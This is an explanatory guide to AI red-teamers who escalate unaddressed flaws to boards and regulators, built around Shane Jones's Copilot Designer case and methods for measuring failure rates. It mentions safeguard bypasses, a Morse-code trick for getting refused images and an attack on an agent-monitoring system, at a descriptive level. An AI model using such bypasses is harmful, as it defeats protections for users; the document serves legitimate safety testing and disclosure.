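# Employee red-teamers who take unaddressed AI flaws to boards and regulators

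## Who tests AI systems from inside, and when a flaw counts as unaddressed

Red-teaming means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models do this to find dangerous behaviour before their customers do. A tester might pose as a fraudster or a lonely fourteen-year-old, talk to the model and record its responses. Employee red-teamers are staff who do this, either as their job or because they noticed something odd and kept investigating. When they report a flaw and nothing happens, some go over their managers' heads, as the Microsoft engineer Shane Jones did in March 2024 when he wrote to the company's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator.

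*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "red-teaming" to US military war games, in which part of a force played the enemy and red stood for the Soviet Union. The term then spread to cybersecurity, and from there to AI. The official US definition of *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, in the glossary of the standards agency NIST, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often with the developers' cooperation. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), the field has no agreed scope, structure or criteria for the exercise, and some of it may be for show. A company's statement that it red-teamed a model is therefore weak evidence about the model unless the company also says what the testers tried and what it did with the results.

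For a close view of the daily work there is Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, who interviewed 17 testers and people close to testing in China. The work ran in four steps: guess what might go wrong, design an attack, run it, propose a remedy. Facing the red team stood a blue team of defenders, often the same developers who had trained the model. Testing mostly arrived late. Eleven interviewees placed it after the software was built, and four placed it just before public release. By then a serious finding means rework and perhaps a missed launch, so the person who brings it may be unwelcome for reasons that have nothing to do with whether the finding is right. (The sample is small and more than half of it had under a year's experience, so it shows what can happen inside a company, not how often.)

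### Four kinds of tester

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, sorts evaluators by their independence from the developer into in-house staff, contracted testers, and researchers with no contract. When a flaw is ignored, the in-house group needs to be divided further, because the law can treat employees whose job is safety differently from colleagues who happened to find the problem.

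Staff assigned to test AI systems have the deepest access. They may see unreleased models, monitoring logs and earlier incident reports, and they can ask the engineers how the training went. But someone else usually decides what they test. One tester at a social media company told Ren and colleagues that his team worked from a fixed list of keywords and discussed nothing beyond it. Pendse and colleagues note that employers also encourage or require red-teamers to keep their findings inside the organisation.

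Their legal position depends on where they work and what they test for. In California, home to several of the largest developers, any employee may report a suspected breach of law to a government agency or a superior, and the employer may not punish them for it. The state's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) goes further, as Institute for Law and AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. It lets "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The statute, in the copy published as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also forbids developers of the most powerful models to write contracts that block such reports. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people,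 or cause over a billion dollars in damage. Someone who tests whether a model helps with biological weapons is therefore very probably covered, but someone who tests only for sexual imagery may not be.

Staff who test on their own initiative often start with little more than a customer has, the released product and some free time, but they know whom to tell about a flaw. Their employment contracts bind them to the same secrecy as their colleagues. They keep the general right to report illegality, but they are less likely to be "covered" than staff assigned to test, and the Institute for Law and AI thinks the courts may end up deciding who qualifies. In practice the two groups overlap, and three of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed were engineers who also worked as red-teamers.

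Contractors do a good deal of the industry's red-teaming, but their access is limited to the work they are commissioned to do. OpenAI, for example, vets a network of outside testers and chooses whom to engage for each project, with some members working as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Whether contractors are protected as whistleblowers depends on the law that governs their contracts. California's whistleblower law, including SB 53, does not cover them, though a person who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue in court that they are really an employee. The EU's Whistleblowing Directive, by contrast, protects contractors, subcontractors, suppliers and even job applicants, according to a guide by Koivula and Koch, and since 2 August 2026 it has explicitly covered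 breaches of the EU AI Act. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the EU's AI Office has run a reporting tool open to contractors since November 2025.

Outside researchers have no job at the company to lose and no duty to keep its secrets unless they join one of its programmes, but they also have the least access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that most third-party assessment still relies on public information and public products. Outside researchers' legal risk comes from the product's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reviewed seven leading developers and found that none fully protected good-faith outside research; some companies suspended researchers who reported flaws. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research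 under the main anti-hacking statute, but HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, told CyberScoop that the policy does not necessarily cover all AI research. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a safe harbour to fill the gap, but only companies that sign up are bound by its promise not to take legal action against honest testers.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement, between contractor and outsider, in which independent evaluators work inside a developer's offices with employee-like access. In March 2026, a staff member of METR, an evaluation organisation, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. Despite their access, these evaluators have no protection from retaliation under SB 53, so any protection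 depends on terms they negotiate beforehand.

### What counts as a flaw

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow a violation of an explicit or implicit policy about a system's safety, security or other undesirable effects. It is the broadest of four terms, and a flaw can exist before anyone is hurt and without anyone intending harm. Because the policy can be implicit, a problem can count as a flaw even if the company never wrote down the rule it violates.

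An incident is an event that has already caused harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazards and vulnerabilities are both conditions that may lead to an incident. The terms differ mainly in who uses them, with safety engineers using "hazard" and security professionals using "vulnerability". Longpre and colleagues built a reporting form that separates the cases with two questions: has the flaw already caused harm, and could someone with bad intent use it?

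An imaginary pharmacy chatbot is meant never to give dosing advice. If it does so whenever a customer writes in Portuguese, it has a flaw. If it sometimes confuses milligrams with micrograms, it exposes honest customers to a hazard. If hidden text in an uploaded file can make it reveal another patient's prescriptions, it has a vulnerability. If a customer takes the wrong dose and ends up in hospital, that is an incident. Hazards and vulnerabilities are also flaws, and a tester who reports one is trying to prevent an incident.

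### When a flaw stays unaddressed

A reported flaw can stay unaddressed in four ways: the company may fail to reply, refuse to act, fix only part of the problem, or accept the risk without telling the people who bear it. A partial fix might block the exact prompt in the report while a reworded one still works. Under European law, comparable criteria determine when a whistleblower may go public. As Koivula and Koch set out, these are whether anyone responded appropriately within three months, whether the investigation was adequate, and whether the action was sufficient, so acknowledging a report and then doing nothing is not enough.

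In one episode from interviews by Ren and colleagues, an outsourced team testing weather-prediction software reached its back-end systems and paused the sensors that fed the AI. Leaders at first liked the fabricated disaster stories the team had generated and considered using them in social media promotion. Then they ordered the attacks to stop. The tester recalled that they were furious and wanted the blue team, the defenders, to win. The defenders could not repair the weakness, which lay in the system's architecture, and it remained after the testing ended.

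Most disputes are less clear, because the company may have understood the report and decided, for defensible reasons, to accept the problem. OpenAI's internal reporting policy addresses this kind of disagreement. Three questions help distinguish a reasoned decision from a failure to act.

Someone with authority over the risk should decide what to do about a flaw, and preferably not only the manager whose launch date depends on it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers make a named senior employee formally accountable for responding to evaluators' findings, with serious unresolved concerns going to the board. Their proposal concerns outside evaluators, but the same reasoning applies to staff.

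A decision-maker who has read only a one-line summary of a report has not weighed it. They need to know how to reproduce the failure, whom it affects and how often it happens. Longpre and Appel want reports about a model's outputs to include statistics on how often the bad ones appear. This protects both the person reporting the flaw and the person deciding what to do about it, because a failure in one conversation out of a million calls for a different answer from a failure in one out of ten.

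Whether a flaw counts as unaddressed also depends on whether the company told the people exposed to it. A warning, an age rating or a published description of the limitation can be enough. The company need not publish instructions for triggering the flaw, and doing so before a fix exists would often be irresponsible.

The answers can conflict. If a chief executive reads every page, accepts the risk and says nothing to customers, the decision was informed, but the flaw still counts as unaddressed because other people bear the risk without knowing it. Testers often cannot answer the questions themselves, particularly the first, so it makes sense to put them to the company in writing. A company's refusal to say who decided does not prove negligence, but it gives the tester a fair reason to take the matter higher.

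Companies can have good reasons for not fixing a reported flaw or withdrawing a product. Every model has flaws, and a persistent tester can get something ugly out of almost any of them. Longpre and colleagues, who want far more reporting than exists today, accept that developers cannot find all the critical flaws, particularly when customers use a system in settings nobody planned for. Withdrawing a product also takes it away from everyone who uses it well, and a company can instead add filters, age limits or warnings, or market the product more narrowly. A tester who has found one failure may not know about the many others waiting to be fixed, some of them worse. Companies can also fairly ask for specifics. When thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter about AI risk in June 2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*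 complained that such letters rarely connect their warnings to actual products and decisions. The signatories had already said in the letter that confidentiality agreements stopped them from saying more.

But a deliberate decision can also be a bad one. An engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company told Ren and colleagues that the firm aimed to be the "second least" compliant in AI safety, since regulators would go after the worst offender. The firm had plainly considered the regulator's attention and its shareholders' interests, but not the people exposed to the product.

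### Three sample flaws

Three invented cases make the later choices easier to compare.

Flaw A is in an image generator that its maker markets for all ages. When a user asks for a picture of a nurse on a night shift, it produces a sexualised one. Anyone with the product can reproduce this, so a tester needs no secret documents. The fault is that the product does not match its marketing. Blocking the word "nurse" would not fix that, but the company could honestly fix it either by stopping the behaviour or by no longer telling parents that the tool suits children.

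Flaw B is in a chatbot safeguard meant to notice when a young user is in distress and steer the conversation towards help. The safeguard works in short exchanges but fails in long ones with minors, yet the company tells the public and its investors that it works. An outsider might find the failure, but showing that the company knew about it when it made those statements probably requires inside evidence. The third question is whether the people exposed were told. Here the company has given a false assurance that parents are relying on, which is worse than saying nothing.

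In Flaw C, a company releases a frontier model, one of the most capable and expensive kind, without a safeguard that its own published safety framework requires. The missing safeguard might be a monitor that blocks help with biological weapons. Outsiders can read the framework, but perhaps only staff can see that the monitor is not running. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. According to the text in AGORA, the developer may also change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A company that thinks the monitor is pointless can therefore drop it openly. In Flaw C, the company has neither installed the monitor nor published a change.

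### The usual order of steps

The law does not always require workers to report in a set order. Under the EU directive a worker may go straight to a public authority, and SB 53 lets a covered employee report to the state's attorney general without first trying the company. Still, most testers do well to escalate one step at a time, since each step gives the company a chance to repair the flaw and leaves a clearer record if it does not. The tester first records the flaw so that someone else can reproduce it, then reports it through an internal channel and sets a deadline for an answer. If the deadline passes, or the answer fails the three questions, the tester writes to the board, and then to a regulator with authority over the particular wrong. Going public usually comes last, because it is the hardest step to reverse and often has the least legal protection.

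## The Copilot Designer case at Microsoft

Shane Jones went public two weeks after his first report, nearly three months before he wrote to Microsoft's board and the FTC. The fullest record of the case is Jones's *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to a committee of the board. He attached his letters to OpenAI, politicians and the FTC, along with a post he had written for colleagues. These documents give only his side. Microsoft and OpenAI responded in short press statements, in which they disputed his first finding but not his dates.

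### A spare-time tester

Copilot Designer generated images from typed descriptions. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator. Around the end of September, Microsoft moved it to DALL-E 3, a new image model from OpenAI. Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and had an observer on its board.

It was unclear from the start which company was responsible for harmful images. OpenAI controlled the model, but Microsoft added its own filters. In October 2023, when users of the message board 4chan were making hateful images with the tool, an OpenAI spokesperson said that Microsoft "implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3", according to Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023). Two months later, Microsoft referred Jones to OpenAI.

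Jones was a principal software engineering lead who had been at Microsoft for about six years. His job involved AI products for retail customers, according to an Associated Press story in The Durango Herald, but he had no part in building Copilot Designer. Press accounts differ on whether he was assigned to test it. GZERO Media's *Troubling images plague Microsoft's Copilot* describes him as a red-teamer "tasked with testing this technology". Jones himself wrote of "my own independent research" and "personal red teaming work", and The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) also describes him as volunteering in his spare time. His own description is the better evidence, so he was testing on his own initiative. He began in November 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024).

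### Two weeks in December

On or just before 1 December, Jones found a way past some of the safeguards meant to stop DALL-E 3 from producing harmful images. He told his leadership team, who asked him to file the problem in Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. A responder replied the same day. Jones later told GeekWire, for *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*, that the responder wrote that the team watched for cyber threats to Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts, and that the problem he reported seemed to affect neither. The responder suggested he try OpenAI's website and closed the case.

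The reply was reasonable for a team that looks for intruders on a network, but poor for Microsoft as a whole, which sold a product built on the model. The team named nobody at the company who would take on the report, so the engineer who had found the flaw also had to find someone who could fix it.

Jones sent the details to OpenAI through its website on 9 December and heard nothing. On the morning of 14 December, he published an open letter on LinkedIn to OpenAI's directors and to Microsoft, as the board's observer, saying the vulnerability was still open. Five days is a short wait in software security, where researchers often allow 90. He urged the board to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, both in OpenAI's own products and in the service other companies used to build on it. He also wanted a review of the model's whole development, starting with the removal of harmful material from its training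 data, and thought OpenAI would probably have to retrain the model before it could be released safely.

Jones did not explain how the bypass worked, which kept the letter from serving as instructions for others but also left readers with little to check. By then he believed that DALL-E 3 had systemic problems well beyond that one vulnerability, but he described the violent images only in general terms and gave no prompts. That was little evidence for asking a company to withdraw its main image model, and he makes a much better case in his later letters.

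Jones promptly told his managers what he had posted. Soon afterwards, his own manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete it, and that he should do so at once, without waiting for an email explaining why. He deleted it. According to Jones, the email never came, though he repeatedly asked for an explanation over the following month and offered to help fix the vulnerability.

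A legal department could have ordinary reasons to object when an employee publicly calls for a business partner's product to be taken off the market. Microsoft came closest to giving one in January, when it said it had wanted to validate and test Jones's concerns before he escalated them publicly. It could have told him this in December, but its silence led him to suspect a worse reason. In March he asked Microsoft's board to investigate whether the company's lawyers had interfered with OpenAI's directors.

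### The January letters and the companies' denials

In late January 2024 the news site 404 Media traced explicit fake images of the singer Taylor Swift to a Telegram group whose members used Microsoft Designer, among other tools. On 30 January Jones wrote to Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith, and Bob Ferguson, the attorney general of Washington state, where Microsoft has its headquarters. He told them that this was the kind of abuse he had warned about and that Microsoft had known of the vulnerabilities. He did not claim that the group had used his method.

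He asked them to look into the risks of DALL-E 3 and similar image generators, and into how the companies behind them governed themselves. He also wanted the government to set up a system for reporting and tracking AI risks that employees could use without fear of retaliation. In February he met staff of the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had investigated the report and confirmed that his techniques "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image generators. It said it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that he use them. It later added that, because the report concerned an OpenAI product, it had encouraged him to use OpenAI's channels, and that a senior Microsoft product leader had also passed his feedback on to OpenAI.

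OpenAI said that it had investigated the report immediately and that the technique did not get past its safety systems. The company said it had filtered the most explicit sexual and violent content out of the training data and built classifiers, programs that sort images by content, to steer the model away from harmful output. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT and the developer service refused requests that named a public figure, and the company filtered every image before showing it to the user and used outside experts for red-teaming.

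Jones answered that evening that he had used the internal channel, and he provided the text of the reply that closed his case. He said that as of five o'clock, nobody at Microsoft had contacted him to discuss his concerns. When asked, he said he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection if he needed it.

Nobody outside the companies can settle whether the bypass worked, because neither side has published the method or the test results. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to, since a trick can defeat one safeguard, such as a check on the wording of a request, and still fail against another that inspects the finished picture. Jones claimed only to have bypassed "some" of the guardrails. But he also said that the method let a user create disturbing, violent images, and he could not have seen any if the final filter had caught them all. One of the companies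 may also have fixed the flaw before testing for it. The December finding is unproven on the public evidence, and the two denials deserve real weight.

If OpenAI investigated at once, it apparently did not tell Jones. A two-line reply on 10 December saying that the method had failed in testing might have prevented the open letter, or at least pushed him to show his evidence.

### The pictures that needed no trick

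The denials covered the technique Jones had reported in December, but by February he was complaining mostly about the images Copilot Designer produced when users weren't trying to bypass its safeguards.

On 14 February he posted in the Senior Leader Connection community on Viva Engage, Microsoft's internal social network. The post drew more than 70,000 views. He proposed withdrawing Copilot Designer from public use while Microsoft fixed it, and quoted the chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had said of deepfakes in a television interview, "we have to act".

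His main example was the prompt "car accident". The tool responded with an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in only her underwear, and several of women in lingerie sitting on the bonnet or walking in front of the car. Another prompt, "pro choice", routinely gave results he called insensitive or outright alarming. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* describes some of them, including demons about to eat an infant. When he asked for teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, he got a seemingly endless supply of photorealistic images of children with guns. He also wrote that the product did "a pretty good job" of catching widespread gun violence and blood.

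The car accident images closely resemble Flaw A, the invented example of the nurse on the night shift, and outsiders could check them just as easily. That made them much stronger evidence than the December bypass, which the companies could dismiss by saying that their filters had worked.

Jones argued that the companies had known about this tendency from the first day. He quoted the DALL-E 3 system card, an October 2023 document on the model's testing and risks, in which OpenAI reported that harmless prompts could occasionally produce suggestive images, particularly of women. The passage concerns "DALL·E-early", a version that preceded the release, so it does not show that the finished model still had the fault. Jones's own images are the evidence for that. The card does show that OpenAI had identified the problem before launch and published it. Microsoft could have read the public card,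 and Jones says he also sent such images to its Office of Responsible AI.

He told the Associated Press that the "core issue" lay in OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he was seeing in Copilot Designer. If he was right, Microsoft could have improved its own filters without waiting for OpenAI to retrain the model, and its advice to take the matter to OpenAI was at best an incomplete response.

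### The letters of 6 March

On 6 March Jones wrote to the Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee of Microsoft's board, chaired by Penny Pritzker, and to Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC. He published the FTC letter on LinkedIn, according to a CNN story that WHDH ran under the title *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive*.

He sent the directors a link to an archive of more than 200 worrying images from Copilot Designer and asked for three independent inquiries. The first would investigate whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete his letter, though he admitted he did not know whether Microsoft had passed the letter on or had simply wanted to avoid bad press. The second would investigate management's decisions to keep marketing AI products with significant safety risks without telling consumers, including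 children, about those risks. The third would review how Microsoft handled reports of AI incidents.

Jones supported that last request with his most specific evidence. He called Microsoft's reporting channels "confusing, inconsistent, and immature", though the company had told the press they were robust. The Office of Responsible AI took reports through a shared email address that forwarded messages to five employees. People who wrote to it got no tracking number and knew of no deadline for a reply, and as far as Jones could tell, nobody monitored the inbox around the clock. He knew of no system at Microsoft that tracked responsible-AI reports from filing to resolution, though the company had long had one for cybersecurity. A senior leader on Copilot Designer told him that the office did not forward reports about the product to the product's team.

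If that leader was right, Jones could have written to the alias every day without reaching anyone who could change the software. The directors were well placed to find out, since Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes the office as reporting into the board. They could have asked for the last fifty reports and what happened to each, without having to decide whether any particular picture was harmful.

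In his letter to the FTC, Jones asked the agency to help educate the public about the risks of Copilot Designer, especially parents and teachers who might recommend it for schoolwork. He also hoped it would work with companies such as Microsoft to make AI safer and disclose its risks more prominently. He did not ask for a fine or a recall. He objected that Microsoft advertised Copilot with the line "Anyone. Anywhere. Any device." and rated its Android app "E for Everyone", while people inside the company knew that the tool could add sexual content to innocent requests. It was up to the FTC to decide whether this was legally deceptive.

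He also told Khan that he had urged Microsoft for three months to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. By his account, when the company refused, he suggested that it at least add a warning and raise the app's rating to "Mature 17+", but it did neither.

Microsoft's refusal of Jones's smaller requests, for a warning and a different age rating, is the hardest to excuse, because both changes would have left the product available to adults. A company can reasonably decline to shut down an image generator over 200 bad pictures collected by an employee. Jones did not say how many harmless images he had generated, so his archive cannot show how often the failures happened. He also mixed clear failures with matters of taste and politics, listing political bias, religion and conspiracy theories beside the sexualised images. Google had recently chosen another partial restriction. After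 its Gemini chatbot produced historically false pictures of people, including people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms, Google stopped it from generating people and left the rest of the service running.

AIWI's *Shane Jones*, a case study by a group that supports AI whistleblowers, reports that Jones had met senior managers responsible for Copilot Designer and that a Microsoft spokesperson said the company had arranged meetings for him with staff who worked on responsible AI. So people with some authority over the risk had probably heard the details. It is not known what they decided or why. The people exposed to the flaw were told very little. OpenAI had published its system card, but few parents read system cards, and Jones found no prominent notice in the product.

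The broadcaster CNBC broke the story on 6 March. In a statement to CNBC, Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated their efforts to test its technology. It again encouraged staff to use the internal channels, so that it could "appropriately validate and test their concerns". Microsoft did not mention the age rating or the missing warning in the statement.

### What Microsoft changed, and why

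CNBC's reporters repeated Jones's tests and got similar pictures. *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, published by Tom's Hardware the same day, also reported similar results from repeating the tests. Tom's Hardware had reported comparable problems in January. Because others had now reproduced the results, the case no longer depended on Jones's word or his archive.

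By 8 March Microsoft had changed the product. The Decoder, citing CNBC, reported that Copilot now blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. It also blocked requests for images of children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles. A new notice warned users that they could lose access to the tool after repeated violations.

Microsoft's fix was partial. CNBC could still generate car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces, and images of Disney characters that might infringe copyright. Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing* recounts that the prompt "automobile accident" still produced women in revealing, lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. When the site's writer tried the phrase alone, Copilot refused, but a polite question containing it produced several pictures, none with women in lingerie.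 The new blocks also affected harmless requests. Copilot would no longer make "an image of a pro life person", and its message said that it sometimes blocked safe content by mistake. Microsoft had stopped certain words from reaching the model, but the model still tended to produce sexual content that nobody had asked for, the problem Jones had put first in his letter to the FTC.

Jones's letters and the CNBC story came out on the same day, so the timing doesn't show whether the letter to the FTC led to these changes. The choice of prompts is more informative. Jones had named "pro choice" and the teenage assassins three weeks earlier in an internal post, which drew 70,000 views, and both prompts still worked in March. Microsoft had the information but did not act on it until reporters had it too. "Four twenty" is not in the text of his letters, although it may have been in the archive.

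In earlier episodes, too, Microsoft seems to have responded more to publicity than to private reports. In October 2023 it blocked prompts after users spread images of cartoon characters carrying out the 9/11 attacks, according to OECD's *Bing Image Creator Used to Generate Offensive 9/11-Themed Content Featuring Cartoon Characters* (2023). OECD's *Microsoft Restricts Bing AI After Disney-Inspired Copyright Violations* (2023) records that the company blocked certain terms the next month after people used the tool to imitate Disney. Fear of a lawsuit may have contributed to that decision. After the Taylor Swift images spread in January, Microsoft said that it had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". Windows Central observed that such adjustments often come only after images make headlines. Private reports from outside the company also went unanswered, according to Josh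 McDuffie, an artist who showed in late December how to get gruesome pictures of politicians out of the tool. He said he had been reporting the problem to Microsoft for weeks without a reply.

Microsoft said it continuously monitors its filters and adjusts them to limit abuse. That may be true in general, but it does not explain why prompts its own engineer had reported stopped working in the same week that CNBC published them. Publicity is the most likely immediate cause. The engineer's letters still mattered, because an employee writing to a federal regulator is more newsworthy than another disturbing image, and the letters gave reporters specific claims to test. Nothing public suggests that the FTC or the board intervened in those two days.

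### What became of the complaint and of Jones

The FTC confirmed that it had received the letter but declined to say more (O'Brien, 2024, *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*). No later FTC action on the complaint or inquiry by Microsoft's board is public, and AIWI found no public information on whether either had met any of his requests. Either may have acted privately, since the FTC usually keeps its investigations confidential and a board can commission a review without announcing it. Microsoft never took Copilot Designer off the market in response to his warnings.

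Jones kept his job at Microsoft. AIWI lists him as a principal software engineering manager there who still red-teams AI products in his spare time. His relations with OpenAI improved. The company met him to discuss his concerns and later thanked him publicly for another finding, that users could get DALL-E 3 images through a GPT-4 model by using Morse code for requests it would have refused in English.

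## Proving the flaw and keeping the record

Shane Jones's archive of images showed Microsoft's directors that Copilot Designer could fail, but not how often. AI models rarely give the same answer twice, so a tester has a much stronger case if they count every trial from the start, including those with harmless results.

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, and picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely option. Image generators usually start from random noise, so the same request gives a different picture each time. One bad output therefore shows only that the model can fail, which its maker almost certainly knew already.

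Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using tricks to get around their safeguards. When one model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered each request once, always choosing the most likely word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. With enough attempts, a tester can apparently get a harmful answer to most requests, so a company can fairly ask how many attempts a screenshot took. But rare failures still matter in a popular product, because at a million queries a day, a failure rate of one in a million means about one harmful answer every day.

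A company can wrongly dismiss a report if it tries the prompt only once and sees nothing wrong. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful requests through four small open models, 20 times each, at different temperatures and with different random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests were refused in some runs and partly or fully answered in others. Setting the temperature to zero, which should remove the randomness, reduced this inconsistency but did not eliminate it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) likewise reports failures in about 5.5% of answers at temperature zero, and warns that three or fewer samples cannot show that a model is free of failures. Larsen's models are far smaller than today's leading ones, so Larsen's exact percentages may not apply to those.

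### From a bad picture to a failure rate

People who judge flaw reports already distinguish between a single bad output and a systematic failure. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, and filed 200 reports. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues (2024) report in *To Err is AI* that the judges sent most of them back at the first check, most often because the report gave one example of a known kind of failure and no evidence that it was systematic. The judges then began paying $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. One security engineer, frustrated when they rejected his single prompts, learned to show general failures and earned $2,350.

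To prove Flaw A, in which an invented image generator sexualises a nurse on a night shift, the tester first writes down the exact prompt, the number of trials and what will count as a bad picture, such as nudity, underwear or a sexual pose. Fixing the number of trials beforehand keeps the tester from overstating the rate by stopping as soon as the count looks bad. The tester then runs the prompt 100 times, opening a new session each time so that earlier pictures cannot influence later ones, and records every result. In this example, six of the 100 pictures are bad.

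The best estimate of the failure rate is 6 ÷ 100, or 6%, but another hundred trials would probably give a slightly different count, so the report needs a margin of error. The usual textbook formula is unreliable here. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show, it tends to make the margin too narrow when there are fewer than a few hundred trials, and if there are no failures at all it gives a margin of zero. One of the methods they recommend instead is the Wilson interval. With a rate *p* of 0.06, *n* = 100 trials, and *z* = 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence, it works out as follows:

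- Centre: (*p* + *z*²/2*n*) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = (0.06 + 0.0192) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.0763
- Half-width: *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.000564 + 0.000096) ÷ 1.0384 = 0.0485

The interval runs from 2.78% to 12.48%. If many testers repeated the exercise, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The tester can write that the prompt fails between one time in 36 and one time in eight.

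Suppose the company says it has fixed the flaw, and the tester runs the prompt 20 more times and sees no bad pictures. If the rate were still 6%, each trial would have a 94% chance of being clean, so the chance of 20 clean trials in a row would be 0.94²⁰, or about 29%. With 100 trials the chance falls to 0.94¹⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, so 100 clean trials are good evidence that something improved. The evidence is slightly weaker than this suggests because the old rate might really have been 3%, in which case an unrepaired product would pass about 5% of the time. A clean run also doesn't prove that the flaw is gone, since the Wilson interval for no failures in 100 trials still reaches almost 4%.

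The tester should also try other wordings. The company may have blocked only the word "nurse", as Microsoft blocked some of Jones's prompts while close variants still worked. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Each wording needs its own count, because ten trials each of ten prompts do not give the same information as a hundred trials of one.

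A failure rate also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the rate by the number of queries to estimate how many failures a product will cause. If people typed the nurse prompt 10,000 times a day, a 6% rate would mean about 600 bad pictures. But the same paper reports that one model produced gibberish in 6.1% of its answers, which counts as a failure only under the broadest of the paper's three definitions. For Flaw A, it would help if a colleague also scored the pictures, without knowing which ones came after the fix. An AI judge is quicker but less reliable. The two that Larsen used agreed on 89% of the answers they both labelled. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against running statistics on an AI judge's raw scores, even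 when the judge seems to agree closely with people. Arawjo's software also does not report statistics on fewer than 15 trials. Flaw A needs no AI judge, because two people can look through a hundred pictures in an afternoon.

A well-measured flaw can still fall short of a company's threshold. OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty programme for safety flaws in March. To qualify, an attack that uses hidden text to take over a user's AI agent had to work at least 50% of the time. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. A frequency threshold helps a company manage its staff's limited time, but it is a poor guide to harm, because even a 6% chance of a sexualised picture is high for a product that parents give to children.

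### What goes into the report

The person who receives the report should be able to repeat the test without asking the tester anything. For Flaw A, the main entries might look like this:

| What to record | Invented entry for Flaw A |
|---|---|
| Model and version | Image generator 3.2, as shown on the settings page on 9 November 2026 |
| Access route | Public website, free account, in Canada |
| Settings | All defaults, square picture, new session for each trial |
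| Exact prompt | "A nurse on a night shift" |
| Expected behaviour | The maker advertises the product as suitable for all ages |
| Trials and failures | 100 trials, 6 bad pictures (6%; 95% interval 3% to 12%) |
| Who could be harmed | Children using the product; nurses, through demeaning images |
| Reports so far | Sent to the product safety team on 10 November, ticket 4471; no reply by 24 November |

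The access route matters because the same model can behave differently in different products, as Jones believed DALL-E 3 did in ChatGPT and Copilot Designer. While processing reports, the DEF CON organisers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had expected, which made the model easier to attack.

Stating the expected behaviour gives the company something definite to answer. Another DEF CON participant noticed that OLMo's documentation seemed to support using the model for legal advice, and showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong. The Allen Institute changed the documentation to rule out that use. If a company has published no promise that covers the problem, the tester should explain which implicit policy the behaviour breaks and why users would rely on that policy.

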